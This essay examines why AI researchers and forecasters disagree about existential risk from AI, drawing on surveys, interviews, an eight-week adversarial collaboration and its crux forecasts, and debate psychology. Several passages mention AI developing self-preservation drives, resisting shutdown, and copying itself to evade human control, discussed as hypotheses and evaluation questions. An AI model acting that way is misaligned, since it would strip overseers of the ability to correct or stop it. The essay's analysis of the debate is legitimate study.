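Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements, and they fell into two clusters. Those who agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. The other cluster viewed AI as an uncontrollable agent. They expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned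 about catastrophic risks.

The people don't divide as neatly as these clusters of answers, though. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. At least 20% must therefore have agreed with both.

People who knew the safety terms less well leaned towards the tool view. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of everyone else. Among those who knew instrumental convergence, 29% expected future AIs to be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. The most concerned respondents, though, knew the machine learning terms slightly less well. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the safety research rather than from disagreeing with its premises.

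### Does familiarity cause concern?

The link between familiarity and concern is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Familiarity therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers (the square of the correlation). In the conclusion, Field describes unfamiliarity and low concern as "strongly correlated", which overstates the result.

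About 90% of the people Field emailed didn't reply. A busy researcher who had never heard of alignment had little reason to fill in the survey. Most of the safety researchers came from one programme, the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, which also supported Field's work. People usually apply for a fellowship like this because they are already worried about AI.

Field's percentages and averages suggest that there were only seven or eight safety researchers, but that is enough to affect the results. About 25 respondents knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, so the 15% of them who trusted the off switch were about four people. The safety researchers' average answer was so low that none of them can have been among those four. If seven of them knew the term, which seems likely, leaving them out raises the 15% to about 22%. This is still well below 41%, but it is based on only about 18 people.

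Even a strong correlation wouldn't show whether the knowledge or the worry came first. People who fear a danger are more likely to study it, and most of the vocabulary in the survey comes from writers who were already worried when they coined it. Similarly, someone who can define transubstantiation is more likely than most people to be Catholic, but probably didn't convert because of the definition. Field's other result has the same problem, so the survey is poor evidence either that learning safety terms makes people worry or that learning about Markov random fields reassures them.

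Recognising a term is also different from understanding the idea. About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, even though most barely knew the name of the argument for this. Similarly, 43% of AI experts reported little or no familiarity with the term "empirical risk minimisation", although plenty of people apply the principle every day without using its name. It roughly means choosing the model that makes the fewest errors on its training data.

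Many of the academics may instead have been less worried because they expected less from the technology, a subject on which the safety literature has no special authority. On average, safety researchers agreed only slightly more than academics that self-preservation drives will emerge (3.71 against 3.35 on a scale from 1 to 5). The two groups differed much more on whether AGI is too far away to worry about (1.86 against 3.18) and whether existing machine learning methods can produce it (3.57 against 2.40).

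Some of the written comments fit this explanation. One respondent thought that neural networks could never produce AGI. Another objected to forecasting by extending a line on a graph, because the same method would predict transistors smaller than the smallest physically meaningful length. Both may be wrong, but learning what "scalable oversight" means wouldn't address their objections.

Researchers still disagree about whether current methods are enough to reach AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. In the poll, 52% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought current methods were enough, and 26% thought they might be.

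### Four articles and 97 conversations

Field also ran an experiment, which avoids the question of which came first. The survey software randomly gave each respondent one of four short readings:

- an excerpt from Stuart Russell explaining why AI systems might pursue the wrong ends
- Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mostly about the dangers of other technologies
- part of *Situational Awareness*, a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
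- an article from *WIRED* about preventing the misuse of AI, which didn't mention AGI or existential risk and served as the baseline

When respondents rated the nine statements again afterwards, their answers shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to distinguish from chance. They reacted similarly to all four readings, though they found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Field takes the small shifts as a sign that the two views of AI are hard to change.

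That may be right, but the experiment couldn't have detected a modest effect. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each reading. They spent less than five minutes reading, and nobody checked whether it improved their understanding of the concepts. The result is evidence that one good article won't persuade a sceptical expert, but it doesn't show whether a month spent on the literature would.

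Most of what is known about researchers' first reactions to arguments for existential risk from AI comes from longer conversations. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, presenting the usual arguments and asking what they thought. Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two major machine learning conferences, so few had any special connection to AI safety.

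Field later wrote the survey from 42 of the transcripts, using the language model Claude to pick out the main objections and counterarguments. The researchers commonly replied that AGI is too far away to worry about, that existing methods won't lead to it, that AIs will be tools without goals, and that people can always switch them off. Most of these are claims about the technology, and a competent engineer might make them after thinking about the problem for a few minutes. The safety literature has answers to some of them, such as the argument from instrumental convergence against relying on an off switch.

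Five or six months later, 51% of the researchers told Gates that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This result isn't directly comparable with Field's, though it sounds much better. Gates had no comparison group and relied on people's own accounts, and a lasting effect could be as small as remembering that the problem exists. People may also have answered more favorably because they had spent an hour with a friendly interviewer.

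In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates (2022) looked for characteristics that predicted which conversations had lasting effects, but described the process as messy and gave up on publishing the detailed steps. Gates also noticed that machine learning researchers preferred technical material by other machine learning researchers to philosophical writing. If that is right, some researchers may not know the safety literature because they tried it and disliked its style of argument.

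### Every task or every job?

Field and Gates worked with small samples. The AI Impacts surveys, which Katja Grace has led four times, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, have reached far more researchers. They also show how much an expert's answer can depend on the wording of the question.

Each survey has asked about two milestones. The first is "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is "full automation of labor", when machines could fully take over every occupation. These are the years by which the researchers, taken together, gave each milestone a 50% chance:

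| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2016 date for occupations comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put the milestone 122 years away. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the newest survey. AI Impacts collected the survey's answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026.

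The gap makes little sense, because jobs consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every job, so the date for jobs shouldn't be later than the date for tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) offers the explanation that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the question was about when occupations would become automatable, not when employers would automate them. The question about tasks in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) even included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway. Perhaps people also picture a very powerful computer when they read "every task", and nurses and plumbers when they read "every occupation". According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the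 survey don't know why the gap is so large.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests reporting such answers as a range instead of a single year, for example a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations. A range reflects people's uncertainty better, but we can't tell from it which of the two questions they answered more sensibly.

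Wording also affects the answers about risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) reports that in the 2023 survey, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the version of the question. Portfolio describes a separate study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers answered an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. A campaigner for either side could quote just one of these results, but they are compatible, since someone can think there is a 10% chance of extinction and still worry more about fake videos.

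In the newest survey, the median answer to the general question about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was about 18%. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and analysed 1,580 of the responses. It thinks researchers at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journal it used to find people to invite.

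Individual answers vary widely around the averages. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the answers of 1,321 researchers from the 2023 survey, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. These researchers disagreed widely even though they all had some technical skill, having published at leading conferences or in a leading journal.

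Whether experts worry more than the public also depends on the question. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, which Portfolio cites, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Yet the AI experts in the forecasting tournament gave human extinction a higher probability than the public did in a separate survey. An expert can be both hopeful and worried. Grace reports that 68% of the researchers surveyed in 2023 thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

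### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. None of them can plausibly claim that the others don't understand how the technology works.

In a BBC interview in September 2026, Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" of the risk that AI will wipe out humanity in the next ten years. He added that nobody knows how to estimate that risk. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports both the interview and Bengio's testimony to Canada's House of Commons in March. Bengio said that models that could evade human control were "on the horizon" and that deploying them was unacceptable. LeCun thinks that a drive to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence. Field reports that in 2023 LeCun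 put the chance of catastrophe below 1%.

Their disagreement shows that people who understand neural networks can still differ on whether to worry about extinction. Three people are too few to show that knowledge makes no difference on average. One of them may also have noticed something important that the others missed, but his supporters would have to explain what it is. They can't rely on his award, because all three have it.

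Unfamiliarity with the arguments doesn't explain all scepticism either. LeCun has argued against them in print. Thorstad has examined the shutdown literature in detail, and Alex Turner proved the best-known theorems about power-seeking before coming to doubt what they show about trained systems. Unfamiliarity may still explain why many of the researchers in Field's survey weren't worried.

Hinton's 10% matches the median in the newest AI Impacts survey, but the match does little to confirm his estimate. Kauk put the same survey question to 241 language models, and their median answer was also 10%. About 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating what people had written. People read the same surveys, so they may be repeating published figures too. Ten per cent is also a convenient round number for someone who considers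 a risk serious but can't calculate it.

Staff at the leading AI companies have given some higher numbers. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In a series of video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, said about 50%. These people know current systems unusually well, but many chose their jobs because they were worried. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and that Palisade admits a disproportionate number came from safety teams.

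Researchers can agree about how AI will develop and still expect very different futures. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants described much the same route to automated AI research. AI would first speed up programming, then take over parts of research projects under human direction, and finally run whole projects by itself. All but two were comfortable discussing an "intelligence explosion" as a natural consequence, but they disagreed widely about when it would happen and how fast.

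## Can explanation and debate close the disagreement?

People may need much longer to take in an argument they're inclined to reject than the few minutes of reading in Field's experiment or the hour of Gates's interviews. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk to argue with each other for eight weeks.

### Eight weeks of argument

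In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the project an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would bring them closer together. The eleven sceptical participants were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The other eleven, who were concerned, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. The institute began its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

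The participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds. The sceptics had extra reading about the risk, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with people who work on it. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

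The study defined an existential catastrophe more narrowly than is usual in this debate. It counted only extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world economy below a trillion dollars a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. A future in which many people survive under the permanent control of machines wouldn't count.

At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%.

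Even this small change owed little to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because the public and governments were taking the risk more seriously than they had expected after GPT-4 came out. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. The sceptics' median went up slightly, but their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

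If the sceptics had only been missing the arguments, 80 hours should have made more difference than this. But the institute had picked people whose estimates were still below 1% in the tournament, where Karger and colleagues report that four months of discussion hadn't moved either side much. This made the group less likely to include people the arguments could easily persuade. The result is good evidence about well-informed, committed sceptics, but weaker evidence about an engineer who has never heard of instrumental convergence.

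### Did they understand each other?

At the end, the institute asked participants to list the best arguments on both sides, to check whether the two sides had been talking past each other, as some readers of the tournament results had suspected. The lists matched well. The sceptics said that many separate things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that theory without real examples deserves little weight. The concerned participants attributed much the same points to them. The sceptics could explain the arguments that nobody knows how to align a very capable system and that competition makes companies careless. One sceptic, under the alias Blake, imitated the other side's tone, starting a summary with "Their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding".

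Summarising an argument is a fairly easy test of understanding, as Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge. The tests from the LessWrong essays are harder. Someone can write "alignment is hard" without being able to say what would follow if developers changed the training, and nobody asked the participants to say what would follow. Some participants also complained that the other group had misunderstood them. Still, simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.12% and 20%.

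The lists also contain a clue to what does explain it. The sceptics argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong. A concerned participant wrote that "Non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that survival would require many things to go right. If an outcome needs five independent steps, each with a 70% chance, the chance of that outcome is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The risk of extinction is therefore about 17% if extinction needs all five steps, but about 83% if survival does. A person has to decide which outcome will happen by default before doing this calculation.

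### What a crux is worth

The two groups may have disagreed because they expected different things in the next few years. To find out, participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger dispute. Participants then forecast the answers to the most promising questions, nearly all of which will have answers by 2030.

A good crux has to be able to change someone's mind by a lot, and it also has to have a reasonable chance of doing so. In an example from the study, a concerned participant gives a 25% chance of catastrophe. She thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening and would lower her estimate to 6.2% if it did. From this we can work out that her estimate would rise to 29.7% if the event didn't happen, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average out to what she believes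 now:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

If they averaged 15% instead, she would be expecting to become less worried, and she ought to lower her estimate straight away.

To say how good this crux is, we can measure how uncertain she is before and after learning the answer. The usual measure, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Uncertainty, measured in bits, is 0 for someone who is certain and 1 for someone at 50%. At 25%, she has 0.81 bits. She would have 0.34 bits if the event happened and 0.88 if it didn't, for a probability-weighted average of 0.77. The crux would remove about 0.04 bits, or 5% of her uncertainty, whereas knowing whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all of it. For at least half of the concerned participants, the best crux on the list was worth 5% or more by the study's measure. For at least half of the sceptics, it was worth nearly 10%.

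The sceptics had less uncertainty to resolve, and they could consistently expect only a small chance of a large increase in their estimates. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it above 1%, because those cases alone would bring the average of their possible later estimates above 0.1%.

### Double crux

Resolving a crux that matters to only one person may not bring two people closer to agreement. The Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a method called double crux for finding one that matters to both. Each person asks what would change their own mind, and the two compare answers until they find a shared question. Then they investigate that question instead of repeating the original argument. For example, two people who disagree about whether AI will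 resist shutdown might discover that both their views depend on whether a model trained to stop on request still stops halfway through a long task, which they could then test.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe a perfect case, in which Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen. Alice gives it a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. By 2030 they will know whether it happened, so they will agree about extinction too.

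The real participants disagreed about growth in nearly the same way. The concerned participants' median forecast was a 43% chance that the economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the sceptics' was 2%. If that happened, the concerned group's median forecast for an existential catastrophe would be 26%, and the sceptics' would be 0.5%. They also disagreed about what the growth would mean. One concerned participant would find surviving such a year slightly reassuring, because very advanced AI would almost certainly exist by then and wouldn't have killed everyone. A sceptic thought fast growth might mean that controls on AI hadn't kept up.

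The other questions had the same problem. These are the median answers to some of them, and for comparison, the starting estimates of the risk were 25% and 0.10%:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptical: chance of event | Sceptical: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
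| AIs kill large, growing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction at least 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |

The best shared crux was whether evaluators such as METR would find certain abilities in AI systems. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer should shrink the gap by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. A yes would make the sceptics more worried, while a no would make the concerned somewhat less worried, because AI would have improved for years without showing these abilities.

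The 5% is a little misleading because it counts percentage points. A sceptic who goes from 0.1% to 1% has moved less than one point, but their odds have risen about tenfold. The starting medians correspond to odds of about 1 to 3 for the concerned group and 1 to 999 for the sceptics, a ratio of 333. If evaluators found all three abilities, the ratio would fall to about 33. The two sides would still be far apart in percentage points, which are probably the better measure for deciding how much to spend on safety. But the change in odds shows that the sceptics would take the evidence seriously.

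The answers were also quite noisy. Participants spent about ten minutes on the first version of the evaluator question and about an hour on a later, slightly reworded one, and the concerned group's median for the chance of a yes fell from 40% to 25%. The question about deadly AI incidents also had a short and a long version. The concerned group's median for the risk after such incidents was 37% in the short version, well above their starting estimate, but 17% in the long one, well below it. People may also have had different thresholds in mind. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong thought one criterion for the evaluator question was much harder for a frontier model to meet than the others, and would take a team of human engineers.

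For each group, the most informative question to be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would become more worried if superforecasters did, but it would make no difference to them if alignment researchers became less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think that participants probably trust their peers to have noticed something important, and aren't just conforming. Even if they are right, the strongest crux on each side was not about AI. Apart from the questions about peers, the two groups' top five had nothing in common, which is a problem for double crux.

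The evidence for double crux is mostly testimony from people who use and teach it. Adversarial collaboration has a little more evidence behind it. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own idea held and when their opponent's did. Those scholars could do new studies together and look at the results, whereas the forecasters mostly have to wait until 2030.

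### Theory and demonstration

Both groups gave a 5% chance that a theoretical solution to alignment would be found. If one were found, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk would fall from 25% to 2%, while the sceptics' median wouldn't change. The sceptics' position is consistent, since they distrust theoretical arguments whether they conclude that AI is dangerous or that it is safe.

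Participants said they would respond to demonstrations, but only certain kinds. When asked about four peer-reviewed examples of AI models pursuing the aims that instrumental convergence predicts, the median person in each group said these would make no difference. A sceptic with the alias Gus had already reviewed a paper that claimed to show this, and thought such results would only make people less willing to let AI act on its own. A concerned participant thought such examples were too easy to produce. The sceptics wanted to see AI causing harm in the world, or a finding that it could.

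It is reasonable to distrust long theoretical arguments, because each step can fail and the words often change meaning along the way, as "reward" did. In *unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett and two co-authors make a related complaint. They want to answer their critics but can find no standard argument to respond to.

The concerned side answers that the first convincing demonstration may come too late to prevent a disaster, if Yudkowsky is right that weaker systems reveal little about stronger ones. That is a reason to take precautions, but a sceptic can accept them without raising her estimate of the risk. The evaluator question is useful because a demonstration could settle it without a disaster. Even an incident such as the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face wouldn't be enough, since evaluators would have to conclude that AI has all three abilities.

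### The next thousand years

The groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both thought it likely that AI would exceed human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as misery or the loss of half the population, the sceptics put the chance of at least one such outcome at 30% and the concerned put it at 40%.

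Much of the disagreement is about timing. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics did expect AI to outthink people in nearly every field by 2100, but some of them thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to replace humans in this way, and that a long tail of tasks would still need humans. The sceptics seem to expect a much longer gap between human-level AI and AI far beyond that level than Yudkowsky does.

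Neither timing nor the narrow definition of catastrophe fully explains the disagreement. The institute also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median answer was 32% in the concerned group and 1% in the sceptical group.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the remaining disagreement to different views of how the world changes. The sceptics tended to assume that it usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned started from the species analogy, noting that the arrival of humans was followed by the extinction of large mammals on most continents. People used these views to decide which outcome to treat as the default, which they needed to do before multiplying the probabilities of their five steps.

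### When explanation works

Debate may be the wrong way to close the disagreement. Psychologists have tested whether people's opinions change after they explain how something works or read an explanation of it.

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people overestimate how well they understand mechanisms such as toilets and locks, much more than they overestimate their knowledge of things like the plots of films. In 2013, Philip Fernbach and colleagues tested this in politics by asking Americans to explain, step by step, how policies such as a cap-and-trade scheme for carbon emissions would work. Afterwards people rated their understanding lower, and their opinions became more moderate. Giving reasons for an opinion didn't have this effect.

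Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the experiments and published the results in 2021. People again admitted that they understood less than they had thought, but this time their opinions did not become less extreme.

Reading a good explanation has worked better. Michael Ranney and Dav Clark reported in 2016 that hardly any of the Americans they asked could explain the greenhouse effect. The ground absorbs sunlight and gives off infrared light, which greenhouse gases absorb, so heat escapes more slowly. After reading about 400 words on this, people, including conservatives, understood it better and were more likely to accept that humans are warming the planet.

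Knowing more science in general doesn't seem to help in the same way. Dan Kahan and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 American adults for a study published in 2012. Among people with egalitarian and communal values, those who knew more science and were better with numbers were slightly more worried about climate change. Such people were less worried if they held hierarchical and individualist values, so the gap between the two groups was widest among their best-informed members. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that people use general knowledge to defend what their group already thinks, which is harder to do with a fact about infrared light that they hadn't known.

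Evidence can change even stubbornly held beliefs. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier work in which a chatbot gave believers in conspiracy theories evidence against the specific version each of them believed. Their belief fell substantially and stayed lower.

The studies that used the greenhouse text and the chatbot had well-supported answers to draw on, and nobody has one for AI risk. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) also relied on known answers. It asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and climate change to judge factual claims with the help of AI systems. The researchers could measure whether a debate between two systems made people more accurate because they already knew which claims were true. For AI risk, nobody can yet write the equivalent of the greenhouse text, which would explain how training gives a system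 its goals and whether those goals would survive a large increase in ability.

Explanation can still correct smaller mistakes. Some people think that programmers write a chatbot's rules by hand, or that a program trained with rewards must want its reward. A page of text could help with either mistake. Some of these corrections would make people more worried about AI risk, and others would make them less worried.

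One could also borrow Fernbach's exercise and ask people to explain their own forecasts. A concerned person would trace how a system trained with current methods ends up in control of the world, and a sceptic would trace how its developers notice the problem and fix it. Both would probably find gaps. People may reasonably keep a policy opinion after discovering that they don't know the details, because it can rest on values. Keeping an extreme probability is harder to justify. After discovering a gap, someone at 0.1% should usually raise their estimate and someone at 95% should usually lower it, though Crawford and Ruscio's results suggest that people might admit the gap without changing their estimate.

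It is less clear whether Kahan's finding carries over. The camps have separate social circles, and each group said it would follow its own peers. But most people's political identity doesn't depend on what they think about instrumental convergence, so they may change their minds more easily than they would about climate change.

### A clash of worldviews?

After reading both sides, the journalist Sigal Samuel sensed that ordinary argument wasn't working. In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview* (Vox, 2025), she compares the experience to seeing the drawing that looks like a duck one moment and a rabbit the next. Yudkowsky and Soares's book seemed alarmingly persuasive while she was reading it, and so did the case for AI as a normal technology when she turned to that. Samuel trained in philosophy and usually finds it easy to weigh an argument against its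 opposite, but she found it hard to take both of these seriously at once. She concluded that each was a whole worldview, made up of assumptions, ways of interpreting evidence, methods of prediction and values.

The adversarial collaboration supports much of this. The groups had different assumptions about how fast the world changes and different standards for theory, and they interpreted the same event, such as rapid growth, in opposite ways. This also fits a theorem by Robert Aumann. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that perfectly rational people can't keep disagreeing if they started with the same probabilities and each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Real people aren't perfectly rational, but different starting probabilities alone would be enough to keep them disagreeing.

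Suppose both sides agreed that some discovery multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten. Someone who had put the probability at 0.1% would raise it to about 1%, and someone who had put it at 25% would raise it to about 77%. The gap between them would grow from about 25 percentage points to 76, even though they agreed on what the discovery meant.

Values seem to matter less than Samuel's list suggests. Many of the sceptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high. One said that a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity calls for the same policies as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. The two groups' starting estimates also nearly met, with the highest among the sceptics at 3% and the lowest among the concerned participants at 4%. These participants gave some weight to both stories about AI, whereas someone looking at the duck-rabbit drawing sees only one animal at a time.

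Calling something a worldview can also be a way to avoid arguing with it. Samuel doesn't do this. She says readers have to take each story apart to see whether one of the pieces is faulty, and others have tried. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims in the case for normal technology, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. People can investigate how quickly hospitals adopt a new technology, for example, without first settling what intelligence is. On the other side, Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, treats Yudkowsky and Soares's book as depending on a few open questions.

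Even the starting pictures include factual claims that people can check. The concerned group's picture includes a claim about how often other species died out after humans arrived. One of the six concerned participants who became less worried had learned more about how often this happened.

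## How should an onlooker judge when neither side can show its grounds?

A legislator who must vote on an AI bill can't wait for the two sides to finish checking each other's claims. She has probably heard capable people defend both views, and she may notice, as Goertzel did, that they are surer than their arguments justify. The 2012 post *Strong intutions. Weak arguments. What to do?*, which discussed Goertzel's remark, was partly about people in her position.

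### Weighing the people who hold the intuition

The post suggested that bystanders combine the two sides' views, giving more weight to the side whose intuitions seem more reliable. To judge reliability, they could consider what kind of thinking probably produced each intuition, how many people hold it, and how accurate those people's earlier intuitions were.

Suppose the legislator starts from 25% and 0.1%, the two groups' median estimates at the start of the adversarial collaboration. She thinks the concerned have studied the question more closely, so she favours them by 2:1 on that count. She calls the number of people even. The more worried group in the 2022 tournament was better at predicting the speed of AI progress, so she favours the concerned by another 2:1. Multiplying these gives 4:1, or weights of 80% and 20%:

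0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 0.1% ≈ 20%

Her colleague suspects that many of the concerned studied the subject because they were already worried, so he favours the sceptics by 2:1. He also thinks most of the concerned got the idea from the same few writers, so he counts them as fewer independent opinions and favours the sceptics by another 2:1. He ignores the forecasting record because accuracy on short-term questions barely correlated with people's estimates of long-term risk. His weights are the reverse of hers, and he arrives at about 5%.

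Neither legislator has made an obvious mistake, and the way they combine the estimates matters even more than the weights. With equal weights, averaging the two groups' probabilities gives 12.6%. They could instead take the geometric mean of the groups' odds (1 to 3 and 1 to 999), which is the square root of 1/3 × 1/999, or about 1 to 55. That is a probability of 1.8%.

| Weight on the concerned | Average of the probabilities | Geometric mean of the odds |
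|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.1% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 20.0% | 9.4% |

Averaging the probabilities makes sense if one side is right and the legislator doesn't know which, but averaging the odds makes more sense if both sides are roughly guessing the same number and could easily be off by a factor of ten. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, got a headline figure of about 1.6% and warned that ordinary averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. In the discussion of that work, though, Bates accepted that there was a reasonable case for the simple average.

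The 2012 post also asked participants to treat themselves as bystanders when making important decisions, and to adjust their intuitions for reliability. This is good advice for someone deciding whether to start an AI project, but it could mislead onlookers. If a concerned person and a sceptic both adjusted to 12.6% and announced only that number, a newcomer would think they had reached the same conclusion separately. They would do better to announce both their original and adjusted estimates.

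Judging whose experience is relevant can also require the knowledge that an onlooker lacks. Nielsen (2025) recalls in *ASI existential risk* that Admiral William Leahy told President Truman the atomic bomb would never go off, "and I speak as an expert in explosives". Leahy did know conventional explosives, but a nuclear bomb works differently. Truman would have needed to know some physics to see that Leahy's expertise didn't apply.

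### Tracing the cause

A commenter on *Strong intutions. Weak arguments. What to do?* suggested looking at what caused an intuition. In the commenter's view, the cause counts as a further argument if it would be good evidence once properly written out, but it should count against the intuition if it is something we would normally disregard. As an example of the second case, the commenter gave research suggesting that religious belief begins in childhood, when children see intentions behind all sorts of events.

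The same habit could make people see intentions in a chatbot. But the commenter had also seen a little evidence that young children are vitalists, meaning they think living things contain a special force. This could make people too sure that a machine will never want anything. So either camp's feeling could come from childhood habits.

The commenter slightly overstates the case, because an intuition with a bad cause isn't usually evidence for the opposite view. If someone would fear AI equally whether or not it was dangerous, an onlooker can't learn from the fear whether AI is dangerous. The fear would be evidence of safety only if people were more likely to feel it when AI was safe.

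Another commenter quoted a paper by Robin Hanson about two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. If one of them thinks his view comes from an inherited temperament, and that he could just as easily have inherited the other's, he can't reasonably keep favouring his own view, because the rules of inheritance have nothing to do with the size of the universe. Likewise, a person who thinks she worries about AI because she is a pessimist would need some reason to think her pessimism is connected to how AI systems behave in order to keep favouring her view.

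### When to stop arguing

The 2012 post also recommended an essay by Kaj Sotala on when to agree to disagree. Sotala and a friend had argued in circles until he realised that they had opposite intuitions about models. He thought people could eventually understand most things well enough to build a general model and adapt it fairly easily to special cases. She thought some things were so complex that each special case would take almost as much work as the original model. Each was probably right about some things, and they disagreed about which kind of thing is more common.

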